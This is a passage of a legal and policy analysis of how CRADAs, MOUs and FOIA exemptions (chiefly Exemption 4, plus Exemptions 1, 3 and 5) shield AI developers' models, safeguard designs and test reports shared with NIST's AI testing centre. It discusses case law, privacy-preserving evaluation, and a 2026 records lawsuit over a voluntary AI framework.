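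A requester's better argument is that testing a finished product isn't research and development. In the DeLorme case, the judge rejected a similar claim that scanning charts was merely mechanical, because the scans were one step towards a new product. A safety test, however, might not be a step towards developing anything. The company should therefore have the research plan describe what the tests are meant to develop, such as a better way to measure classifier failures.

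If NIST does protect the findings, the protection lasts five years from when the evaluators developed them, even if the agreement lasts longer. Findings developed in March 2027 would lose this protection in March 2032. The report wouldn't automatically become public then, but NIST would need another FOIA exemption to withhold the findings from someone who asked. Exemption 4 might not help, because it covers information obtained from a person outside the government. The company will probably have retired the model by 2032, but the attack could still work if the company's newer classifiers share the old one's design.

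### How a CRADA compares with an MOU

| | MOU | CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a contract? | Depends on the wording and on what both sides intended | Yes, once the authorised officials sign |
| What must the government contribute? | Possibly nothing | Resources such as staff or equipment, but no money for the company |
| Secrets the company brings in | Only the protection that the MOU promises | Statute forbids disclosure, with no time limit |
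| Results the evaluators produce | Only the protection that the MOU promises | Laboratory may protect them, generally for up to five years |
| Inventions | No standard rule | Government normally gets a free licence |
| Ease of setting up | Can be short and general | Needs a specific research plan and legal review |
| Known uses by the centre | Anthropic, OpenAI, General Services Administration | Consortium members, OpenMined |

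A CRADA protects secrets better than an MOU, but the rows on inventions and ease of setup suggest why the centre might still have started with MOUs in 2024. A CRADA would require evaluators to write a research plan before they began, when they don't yet know what they will find in a new model. Companies may also dislike the invention terms. These are guesses, because neither NIST nor the companies have explained the choice.

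### The consortium agreements

The centre's first large-scale use of CRADAs was the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST on ways to measure AI. In the consortium's founding notice in the Federal Register (2023), NIST said it would ask accepted applicants to sign a consortium CRADA. The group began work in January 2024.

NIST relaunched the consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 and sent the original members draft amendments to their CRADAs. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say that members must name every person who takes part, even informally. This gives NIST a list of who might have seen sensitive material. One of the consortium's six areas of work is sharing approaches to measuring AI's chemical and biological risks.

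The consortium is poorly suited to sharing a frontier model's secrets. Many organisations take part, possibly including a company's competitors, and foreign organisations may apply. NIST also requires members to use a set statement when they mention the consortium publicly, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". A developer that wants its unreleased product tested therefore needs a separate agreement.

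A developer that belongs to the consortium might argue that the statutory ban also covers secrets it shared under an MOU. Paragraph (A) protects information from an outside party "participating in a cooperative research and development agreement", and it does not expressly require the information to have been shared under that same agreement. The argument is weak, because the developer would still have to show that the government obtained the secrets through activities under the technology-transfer chapter, and NIST has said that product evaluations are not part of the consortium. A company could easily raise the argument in a dispute, but it should not rely on it when deciding what to share.

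### Testing without handing over the secret

On March 27, 2026, CAISI announced a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data across organisations. The two will research ways to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). They plan to use OpenMined's PySyft, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes as software that lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or obtaining a copy.

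The usual way to do this is to send the analysis to the data:

1. The owner keeps the sensitive material on its own server and gives the researcher a fake sample in the same format.
2. The researcher writes a program and checks that it runs on the sample.
3. The owner reviews the program and runs it on the real material.
4. The researcher receives only the results that the owner has approved.

In the running example, the evaluators might want to know how often the classifier misses disguised questions about biological weapons. Under an ordinary agreement, the company could send them its ten-page description to check for weaknesses. With this method, the company could instead run the evaluators' program on the classifier and send back only the miss rate. The government would never receive the description, so it would have no copy to leak or release under FOIA. The DeLorme ruling supports the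 point about FOIA, because the judge held that an agency can't withhold records it doesn't have and rejected a demand for files that NOAA had never possessed.

The basic method protects only the company's secrets, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees the questions could train its model to pass them, and some questions may themselves be dangerous. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The company loads its model and the evaluators load their questions, both in encrypted form. The chip produces cryptographic evidence of which software it is running, and only the agreed scores leave the enclave. NIST has not said whether the project will use enclaves.

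These techniques reduce the number of people a company has to trust, but they don't suit every test. CAISI's staff needed to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked before they could build their attack on it, and they could not have learned that from a fixed program that returns a score. Because the owner can review programs, it can also refuse a test that would embarrass it. Even a miss rate alone is sensitive once it is in a government file, and the company would need legal protection for it.

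The OpenMined agreement doesn't give developers that protection. OpenMined is the outside party to the agreement, so a developer whose model the centre tested with the software would have no contract rights under it. The developer would need its own CRADA to be sure that the statutory rules applied.

### Whether the centre can still sign a CRADA

Only a federal laboratory can enter into a CRADA. NIST clearly qualifies, and the centre can rely on NIST's authority as long as it remains part of NIST. Reports from the autumn of 2026 left some doubt about whether it still is.

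CAISSI is probably still part of NIST. The doubt comes mainly from AP's November story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, which called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". But the same story reported that the head of the centre's "parent institute" was also its acting director. This fits with what a Commerce spokesperson said when the centre's last permanent director resigned in July: according to Axios, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the centre. The Commerce Department had announced in 2025 that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST's website still had a CAISSI page in late November 2026.

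In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The move wouldn't end NIST's authority to sign agreements. But the officials who direct a company's tests might then no longer work for the laboratory that signed its agreement, and under the template they couldn't serve on NIST's project team.

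If the Commerce Department separated the centre from NIST, the centre would have to qualify as a laboratory on its own. The statute defines a laboratory as a facility that a federal agency owns, leases or otherwise uses, and where research, development or engineering by federal employees is "a substantial purpose". Offices and computers where government scientists design and run model evaluations could well meet this test. A centre that mostly coordinated other agencies' work, or relied on outside researchers, would have a weaker case. The department would also have to give the centre's director permission to sign agreements.

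Under the template, NIST is the contracting party and can't transfer a CRADA without the company's written consent. A company with a signed CRADA could ask for better secrecy terms in exchange for consenting to a transfer. A company that is still negotiating should ask for written confirmation of which laboratory is signing and who gave its director permission to enter into the agreement.

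## The Freedom of Information Act and its exemption for trade secrets

An MOU can't block a records request and the CRADA statute blocks only some, so a company that shares material with federal evaluators otherwise depends on FOIA itself. An agency has 20 working days to answer a request, though many take much longer. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must justify its refusal to a federal judge, who decides the matter afresh and sometimes reads the disputed documents in private. The company isn't automatically a party to the case, so its secret may depend on how well government lawyers defend it.

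FOIA reaches only "agency records". For material that qualifies as one, the company will rely mainly on Exemption 4.

### What counts as an agency record

The Supreme Court set out the test for an agency record in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). Tax Analysts, a magazine publisher, had asked the Justice Department for the district court tax decisions in its files. The department refused, arguing that the publisher could get them from the courts, but the justices ruled against it. They held that an agency record is something the agency has created or obtained and controls when the request arrives. An agency controls material that came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties, no matter who wrote it. The classifier description in the running example therefore becomes an agency record once NIST receives it for the tests.

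The justices drew this test from two 1980 cases. In *Forsham v. Harris*, private researchers had carried out a federally funded medical study. Their raw data were not agency records, because the agencies had a right to see the data but had never taken possession of them. In the other case, Henry Kissinger had moved notes of his White House telephone calls to his State Department office, but their presence there was not enough to make them State Department records.

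*Forsham* strongly favours a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and lets evaluators use the model through an interface. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, even a contractual right to demand a copy would make no difference until the government used it. A requester might ask NIST to put new questions to the model and hand over the answers, but agencies don't have to create records. In a 2025 case, a judge held that the Defense Department did not have to write a program to combine several databases into a report on uncashed payments.

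When an agency holds a model's weights on its own server, it has obtained them and probably controls them, but it is less clear that a model is a "record". FOIA's definition covers information in any format, including electronic ones, according to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*. Courts have rarely had to decide whether it covers working software. The closest precedent is the Northern District of California's *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), about a video-conferencing program called CLERVER. The contractor that ran Sandia National Laboratories owned the program and had licensed it to private firms. The judge ruled that even if CLERVER was an agency record, the Energy Department could withhold it under Exemption 4. According to the Justice Department, he was the first judge to expressly recognise the competitive harm from releasing commercially valuable copyrighted software.

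The Energy Department had faced the same question in *Case No. VFA-0254*, an internal appeal about another program, NID. Appeal officials told a field office to decide whether the software was a record at all, although it appeared to meet both parts of the Supreme Court's test. A company can argue that weights are a tool and reveal nothing about how the government works. It will seldom need that argument, because weights fit Exemption 4 about as well as anything could. The company supplies them and sells access to them, and developers of closed models guard them closely.

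If evaluators save their prompts and the model's answers on NIST's computers, those logs are agency records. If only the company has a copy, FOIA doesn't cover it under *Forsham*, unless the company has a government contract to manage the records for NIST. A company that wants fewer agency records can therefore offer to let evaluators read the logs on its servers but not download them. Evaluators have a good reason to refuse, since they need their own evidence of what the model did.

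It is also unclear how much of a log counts as one record. In 2024 a Washington judge let an energy regulator treat each text message as a separate record when the requester had asked for messages containing certain words, according to the American Society of Access Professionals' *Case Law Developments* (2025). NIST might likewise treat each prompt and its answer as one record, so a request for logs that mention "sarin" would not cover a whole day's testing. However, the judge contrasted text messages with email threads, in which one message leads to the next, and a long conversation with a model is more like an email thread.

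**Documents marked as company property.** The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) lists four factors that courts consider when control of a document is in doubt: whether the author meant to keep control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes, how far agency staff have relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files. A company might hope to win on the first factor by stamping every page "property of the company, not an agency record". A House committee put a similar notice on its emails to federal agencies. In September 2025 a judge held that the emails were agency records anyway, because the committee had used the same boilerplate on every message without considering its contents. Courts give Congress unusual deference on this point, so a company's stamp would probably achieve even less. The stamp is still worth using as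 evidence that the documents are confidential.

FOIA applies to agencies, which don't include the President's immediate advisers. Other White House offices can be agencies if they have substantial authority of their own. In a 2025 dispute over the cost-cutting U.S. DOGE Service, the Supreme Court added that an office's ability to persuade others doesn't count towards this. The centre's staff report to a White House office. If that office only gives advice, FOIA may not cover its copy of a test report, but the copy in NIST's files would still be an agency record.

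### Trade secrets in the narrow sense

Exemption 4 covers two categories of information, and the first is trade secrets. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), which concerned clinical studies of artificial eye lenses, the D.C. Circuit defined the term much more narrowly than ordinary trade secret law does. Under FOIA, a trade secret is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a business uses to make or process "trade commodities" and that is the end product of innovation or substantial effort. It must also relate directly to the production process. The D.C. Circuit's view carries particular weight because anyone can bring a FOIA suit in Washington. The Tenth Circuit has adopted the same definition.

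Courts have accepted blueprints and drug formulas as trade secrets under this definition, according to the Department of Justice's current guide to Exemption 4. They have been less willing to treat descriptions of what a finished product does as trade secrets. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit ruled that information about which features airbags had and how well they performed was not a trade secret.

AI documents can describe both how a product is made and what it does. A method for training a classifier resembles a blueprint, but a list of the requests that the classifier blocks is more like the airbag data. A court would also have to decide whether access to a chatbot is a trade commodity.

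A company can also lose trade secret status by agreeing to disclosure. The Tenth Circuit concluded in 2002 that documents are no longer secret once their owner lets the government lend or release them to the public. An MOU that allows NIST to publish "technical information about the model" could have that effect, so the company should define exactly what NIST may publish.

### Commercial information

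The company will usually find the second category easier to use. It covers commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. "Privileged" mostly matters for legal advice, so AI companies will argue about the other terms.

The D.C. Circuit gives "commercial" its ordinary meaning, and business information generally qualifies if the company has a commercial interest in it. In 2023 the court added that the information must be commercial in itself, so commercial consequences from disclosure are not enough. In that case, the government had not shown in enough detail why certain contractors' names were commercial.

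That ruling may make it harder to hide which companies take part in government testing. In 2015 a Washington judge allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme, because publicity could affect them commercially. After 2023 a court would probably want a better explanation of why a company's name is itself commercial information.

In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, went further and held that reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces by race and sex were not commercial (Heise and Huff, 2026, *FOIA Court Case Update*). The court considers information commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it pertains to business or trade in the way that sales statistics, profits and inventories do.

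A classifier description should count as commercial because it explains part of a product. A list of known vulnerabilities or an internal policy on prohibited requests has a weaker claim. Companies don't make such documents to sell, and a requester could compare them to a compliance programme. Courts disagree about whether information on those programmes is commercial. In 2021 a New York judge refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial because the government hadn't shown that it was closely tied to information such as sales or marketing data. Judges in Washington have accepted banks' compliance reports as commercial. An AI company can reply that customers, especially large businesses, choose a model partly for its safeguards, but it should be ready to prove this with contracts or sales documents.

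Requesters can take advantage of the courts' disagreement, because FOIA lets them sue where they live, where they have their main place of business, where the records are, or in Washington, D.C. A rival or a journalist in San Francisco can therefore sue there, where the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading applies.

In 2013 a Washington judge held that damage to a company's reputation does not make information "commercial" under the exemption. If evaluators find that a model is far less safe than its maker has claimed, the company needs a reason for secrecy other than harm to its reputation.

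### What "confidential" has meant since 2019

For 45 years, the hardest part of using Exemption 4 was proving harm. Under *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), commercial information counted as confidential only if releasing it would impair the government's ability to get such information in the future or cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. Agencies and companies had to predict how competitors would use a document, often with the help of expert witnesses.

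In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit limited the harm test to information that companies had to submit. It protected voluntary submissions whenever the company did not customarily make such information public. Frontier developers share their models voluntarily, so their secrets would probably have been protected in the D.C. Circuit even under the old law.

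The Supreme Court ended the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food-stamp payments every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the payments. After a two-day trial, a district judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered disclosure. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court, which reversed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress enacted FOIA, and that nothing in that meaning required competitive harm. Three justices dissented in part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

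Under the 2019 decision, information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner must always have kept the information private. The Court did not decide whether an assurance of privacy is also required, because the Agriculture Department had plainly promised the retailers secrecy.

To decide whether a company has kept information private, courts look for practical precautions such as restricted access, markings and nondisclosure agreements. They also want evidence from someone who knows how the company handles the information. In 2022 a judge rejected an agency's own impression of how an industry treated its information, and judges have refused to rely on unsworn letters and emails from companies. An AI company should have an engineer or manager ready to state under oath who can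 open the classifier description and how the company controls copies.

The company can also lose this protection by publishing the information itself. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts in which Anthropic and OpenAI described security improvements that resulted from CAISI's tests. Whatever those posts revealed is no longer private. Details the companies left out can still qualify for the exemption, provided nobody can work them out from the posts.

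**An assurance of privacy.** Judges in Washington treat a missing assurance as one factor among several. Some other decisions have assumed, without deciding, that Exemption 4 requires one. According to the Department of Justice's October 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, agencies should consider both conditions. The assurance can be express, in a letter or regulation, or implied by circumstances such as an agency's long habit of protecting similar records.

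Under the guidance, a company without an express promise of secrecy can't normally expect it for a kind of record that the agency has historically released. NIST published joint test results in 2024, so it is risky to rely on an implied assurance of secrecy for evaluation results, even though the centre has since stopped publishing. An express promise in an MOU avoids this problem, even if the MOU isn't a binding contract.

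If an agency tells a company that it will publish certain information, that information stops being confidential when the company submits it. In 2021 a California judge went further, finding no assurance of privacy in a loan form that merely referred to the Privacy Act and FOIA. He read the reference as a warning that disclosure was possible. A requester might argue that NIST's CRADA template gives a similar warning, because one clause lets NIST disclose information when a law requires it. That argument is weak because the template also promises confidentiality, but a company could guard against it by asking NIST to state that it regards the material as exempt.

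### Information "obtained from a person"

Exemption 4 protects commercial information only if the government obtained it from a "person", which FOIA defines to include companies, universities and state governments but not federal agencies. This is the exemption's most serious weakness for AI testing, because the most sensitive records may be the federal evaluators' own findings.

Courts have dealt with government-written documents in several ways:

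| Case | What government staff produced | Was it "obtained from a person"? |
|---|---|---|
| *Consumers Union v. VA* (1969) | Data from their own tests of hearing aids | No, because only the hearing aids came from outside |
| *Gulf & Western v. United States* (1979) | An audit report that included a contractor's data | Yes, for the contractor's data |
| *Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS* (1999) | An audit that did more than summarise outside information | No |
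| *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004) | Inspectors' notes on raisins' weight, colour, size, sugar and moisture | Yes |
| *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023) | Comments on documents that Boeing had submitted | Yes, because the comments revealed Boeing's information |

The last case is the most important for AI companies, because it comes from the D.C. Circuit and concerns technical safety documents. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft, reviewed Boeing's changes and let it fly again in November 2020. FlyersRights, a passenger group, asked for the documents behind that decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them.

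Four of the documents contained the FAA's own comments. FlyersRights argued that Exemption 4 could cover agency writing that repeated or summarised a company's information, but not writing that analysed or substantially reworked it. Judge Tatel (2023) rejected this distinction in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* because it appears nowhere in the statute. Exemption 4 covers the agency's words if releasing them would reveal confidential information that the company supplied. The agency has to explain why release would reveal that information, and it can sometimes publish an analysis without doing so.

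FlyersRights had also argued that Boeing lost any expectation of secrecy when the FAA and Boeing's chief executive promised transparency. The chief executive had spoken of "the most open book the world has ever seen". The court found that such general promises were far from an explicit statement that the FAA would release these documents. AI companies often make similar promises about safety, and this ruling suggests that they won't lose the protection of Exemption 4 by making a general one. Public concern does not override the exemption either. The deaths gave the public an obvious interest in Boeing's documents, but the court did not weigh that interest against Boeing's.

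Even so, *Flyers Rights* doesn't make every test result company information. Boeing had given the FAA the facts that the comments revealed. If evaluators discover a weakness that the company didn't know about, the company can hardly have supplied it. *Consumers Union* is uncomfortably similar, because officials there received a product, tested it with their own expertise and equipment, and generated new data. But that is an old decision by a single district judge, and *Lion Raisins* supports treating such results as company information, since the inspectors there also recorded what they observed about a company's product. A company has a reasonable argument under *Lion Raisins*, but it would be unwise to hand over a model on the assumption that a court will accept that argument.

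Companies can improve their position by producing the data themselves. Information can come "from a person" even if a federal agency directed its preparation, as courts held in cases about oil and gas records and other outside reports. If NIST designs a test and the company runs it, the results it submits should therefore qualify. However, this makes the testing less independent, because the government has to trust developers to report bad results.

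The same rule affects the agreements. A court held in 2016 that the terms of immigration detention contracts did not come from the contractors, because the government had negotiated and agreed to them. A requester could use that decision to seek the text of the AI centre's MOUs. Drafts written by the other side are different. In a 2023 case about the air traffic controllers' union, a New York judge accepted that draft MOUs the union had sent to the FAA contained information from a person, according to the Department of Justice's *Smolen v. FAA*. A company's opening draft might therefore stay secret even if NIST has to release the signed version.

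### Separable parts and mistaken releases

When part of a document is exempt, the agency must still release any other part that it can reasonably separate, usually by blacking out what it withholds. Courts presume that an agency has done this properly unless the requester produces some evidence that it hasn't.

The FAA entirely withheld two of the four documents that contained its own comments and released the other two with redactions. The court took this as a sign that the agency had reviewed each document individually. An FAA official had explained that further redaction would leave only sentence fragments that were meaningless out of context. Boeing added that even a table of contents could give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. An AI company can make the same argument about the headings in a classifier description, because they might list each stage of the system in order.

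A large volume of material can limit an agency's duty to redact records and release the rest. In *Updates from the Courts*, Mulvey and Holzerland describe a case in which the judge found it unreasonable to make the agency spend 75 to 150 hours redacting recorded interviews with detainees. NIST could make a similar argument about thousands of test conversations, but it would be weaker because staff can search and redact text much faster than video.

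Agencies can also release exempt information by mistake when they redact documents, and FOIA gives them no clear way to recover it. In early 2025, the D.C. Circuit ruled against an agency that wanted its documents back. That July, however, a district judge let the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives recover information that it had released by accident. Everything the bureau wanted back was exempt, and a separate law prohibited disclosure of most of it. An appeal was pending in January 2026. The CRADA statute is also a separate prohibition on disclosure. If the judge's reasoning holds, a company with a CRADA therefore has a better chance of recovering a mistakenly released page than one with an MOU, though recovery helps little once a rival has read it.

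### The foreseeable-harm rule

In 2016, three years before the Supreme Court abolished the old test, Congress passed a rule that partly preserves the question of harm. An agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure. Courts agree that the rule applies to Exemption 4 but disagree about what interest the exemption protects.

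In 2019 a Washington judge required the government to explain how disclosure would cause genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests and thereby discourage others from sharing such information. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, likewise held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that the agency must show foreseeable commercial or financial harm. Together, these rulings restore much of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. A Northern California judge took the opposite view in 2019, holding that the protected interest is privacy itself, so any release of confidential information causes the required harm. He reasoned that requiring more would revive the test the Supreme Court had just rejected.

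The California reading is simpler, but it gives the rule Congress passed in 2016 almost no effect in Exemption 4 cases. The Washington and New York reading gives the rule some effect, and a company should prepare to meet that standard. A general fear of harm isn't enough. In 2022 a Washington judge accepted in principle that disclosure could hurt companies' competitive position, but refused to rule for the agency because its explanation was too vague.

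Exemption 4 protects business interests, not public safety, but an AI company's main reason to hide a working attack on a classifier may be that criminals would use it. To claim the exemption, the company would have to describe the danger in commercial terms, such as the cost of rebuilding the classifier or the customers it would lose while the attack still worked. Other exemptions may address the danger directly.

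The harm from disclosure also fades with time. A description of a classifier the company abandoned three years ago may still be confidential, but a Washington court could ask who would be hurt by its release. A company can avoid that question if a law forbids disclosure. The CRADA statute forbids disclosing secrets the company brought to the agreement, and the Trade Secrets Act may forbid disclosure more generally.

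### Requests to NIST about its AI work

Requesters have already used FOIA to look into NIST's AI testing programme, and the known requests focused on meetings and communications. In April 2024, Feathers, a journalist, asked for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, including those of its working groups (Feathers 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). He told NIST that he would make the documents public. NIST sent several letters and an interim release of documents, and MuckRock, a website that publishes records requests, lists the request as completed. A company should assume that anything NIST gives to one requester will reach the company's competitors.

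In March 2025 the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal organisation, requested all communications between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained certain words, including "misinformation". Such a request can cover sensitive material that the requester had no interest in. If an engineer explains a classifier's weaknesses in an email about misinformation, NIST must find the email, review it and perhaps redact it. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping technical details out of general correspondence and sending them in separate, marked documents.

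Neither request sought a model, a safeguard design or a test report, so they provide no evidence of how NIST would apply Exemption 4 to the material that companies most want to protect.

### A records request in the running example

Suppose a rival learns two months before the launch that the company's model is in testing, and asks NIST for every record about the tests. The company has no CRADA, only an MOU that promises confidentiality for marked information. NIST would normally have to tell the company before releasing anything that might be confidential, so that the company could object.

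When evaluators use a model only through an interface, a rival can't obtain the model itself under FOIA, but it can request the saved conversations. The evaluators wrote the prompts, so Exemption 4 covers a prompt only if it reveals something the company told them, such as the name of an internal classifier setting. The company has a better claim to the answers because its servers produced them. It also sells such answers, which helps show they are commercial even under the Ninth Circuit's test. A requester could cite *Consumers Union* and argue that the government generated the answers by testing a product, but in that case officials produced the data by measuring the hearing aids themselves.

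If NIST agrees with the company, it might release a list of prompts with every answer blacked out. The rival could still learn from the prompts which capabilities worried the evaluators. The company has little control over their release, because the prompts belong to the government.

Exemption 4 protects the classifier description better than any of the other items. The company wrote it, restricts access to it, marked every page and received a promise of confidentiality. Parts of it may also meet the narrow definition of a trade secret. The company can show commercial harm by explaining how much research the description would save a rival. NIST would still have to release anything the company has already published, such as a general statement that the classifier reads both questions and answers. That material might fill half a page of the ten.

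Exemption 4 can protect the release date even if the company only mentioned it on a call and an evaluator wrote it down. In a case about power plants, a court accepted that information was "obtained from a person" when officials gathered it by interviewing company staff. The MOU's promise doesn't cover unmarked information, so the company would have to argue that it received an implied assurance of confidentiality or sue in a court that doesn't require one. In practice, delay may solve the problem. The Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy (2026) in August that it would need more than 20 days to answer a request because of limited resources. If NIST takes two months to answer the rival's request, the launch will already have made the date public.

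NIST would have to review the test report passage by passage. It could black out text copied from the classifier description and, under *Flyers Rights*, any evaluators' comments on the design that would reveal what the description contains. The evaluators' general conclusions, such as a statement that the safeguards need improvement, would be much harder to withhold.

Exemption 4 may or may not protect the successful attack, depending on how the evaluators found it. If they read in the company's description that the classifier checks only the first part of a long answer, and based their attack on that, publishing the attack would reveal the company's design, so Exemption 4 should cover it. If they found the same attack by trying hundreds of prompts through the interface, a court could treat it as the government's own discovery and order its release, even though the danger to the company would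 be the same. The company should therefore ask evaluators to record which of its documents they used for each finding, so that NIST can later explain what a release would reveal. A company that withholds its documents to protect its secrets may leave the most damaging part of the report with less protection under Exemption 4.

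## Exemptions for classified, cybersecurity and internal records, and the 2026 lawsuit

Exemption 4 covers only information that comes from outside the government, but three other FOIA exemptions don't have that limit. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The government has claimed all four exemptions in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 26-3064), the lawsuit over the voluntary framework.

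### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the President. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, no office had agreed to speed up its response or released any records, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

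Protect Democracy sued in Washington on September 1. It asked the judge to make the offices finish searching by September 15 and, by the end of the month, release the records or justify withholding them. The group wanted the records quickly because Congress was about to decide whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law, on which GOLD EAGLE depends. The group's *Complaint* (2026) disclaims any interest in classified information, including the benchmarks that determine which models the framework covers.

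The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a status report filed on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, documents that identify the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

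On October 30, ONCD replied for all four offices. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and were withholding every page. ONCD attached a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it, named after a 1973 case. Protect Democracy has posted the letter and the index, and Bot Mutiny summarised their contents:

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
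|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index contains nothing on GOLD EAGLE's terms. Its only record on legal authority is a draft of the executive order, written nine days before President Trump signed the final version. Protect Democracy could argue that the offices didn't search properly, but an agency only has to show that its search was reasonable.

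The messages to companies began five weeks before officials finished the framework. This fits the complaint's account that the government was already vetting customers for Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models in late June.

No ruling on the withholdings appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The government will have to justify them to the judge, usually through sworn statements from officials. Under the standard quoted in the Justice Department's guide to FOIA litigation, the statements must explain the withholding in "reasonably specific detail", the information must logically fall within the exemption, and neither contrary evidence nor signs of bad faith may undermine the agency's account.

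The case may show how far the government can extend these exemptions to protect companies that share models, safeguard designs or test reports. It won't settle how FOIA treats those materials, because Protect Democracy didn't ask for any of them.

### Exemption 1 and classified records

To withhold a record under Exemption 1, the government must show that an official properly classified it under Executive Order 13526 of 2009. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Judges give these predictions a lot of weight because officials know more about foreign spies than judges do.

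The government's best case for withholding records is for the 28 messages. A trusted partner may have a model that finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, months before the public gets it. A foreign intelligence service with the full list of partners would know whose networks to break into to reach the model. Even if some partners' names are already known, the government can classify a compilation that reveals more than its separate parts.

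However, officials may give classified information only to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, and they must use approved systems. The index lists nearly all the messages as emails to AI companies. If officials sent them over ordinary email or to employees without clearances, a judge may doubt that anyone treated the contents as classified at the time.

The claim is weaker for the framework. In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy reads this as an admission that the framework is unclassified, and notes that the executive order calls for classified benchmarking but never describes the framework as classified. The official spoke generally and anonymously, so a judge won't treat the remark as a formal declassification, but it is still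 contrary evidence that could lead a judge to read the document privately.

The government could answer that it classified the framework later, or that the seven pages include classified details that the official wasn't thinking of. An agency can classify a record after someone has requested it, but the 2009 order requires the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official to make or direct that decision for each document. Protect Democracy should therefore ask who classified the framework and when.

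The wording of ONCD's letter raises another doubt because it matches neither the Top Secret nor the Secret standard. ONCD claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", but the 2009 order uses "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret information and "serious damage" for Secret information. This may only be careless drafting, but the government will have to specify the level in its sworn statements.

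In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none "to hide how the program works". If a judge agreed, the government would have to release the procedural parts of the framework unless another exemption covers them.

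### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law

Agencies often claim Exemptions 1 and 3 together, and sometimes the same test decides both. In a case about intelligence records, summarised in the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), the judge considered under both exemptions whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. ONCD can't use one test for both exemptions because it relies on the 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law, which protects certain technical information whether or not it is classified.

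To withhold information under Exemption 3, the government must identify a qualifying statute and show that the information falls within it. The foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply.

The 2015 law should pass the first step easily. Under 6 U.S.C. 1504(d), an agency must withhold "without discretion" any cyber threat indicator or defensive measure that someone shares with the federal government under the law. The provision also cites Exemption 3 specifically, as statutes enacted since late 2009 must. But courts appear to have little or no experience with it. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), current to July, includes nothing from Title 6 of the U.S. Code, where the 2015 law appears. The list omits statutes that no court has considered, so the law's absence suggests that it is untested rather than rejected. The list does include the CRADA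 statute, citing the DeLorme case and a 2002 Washington decision.

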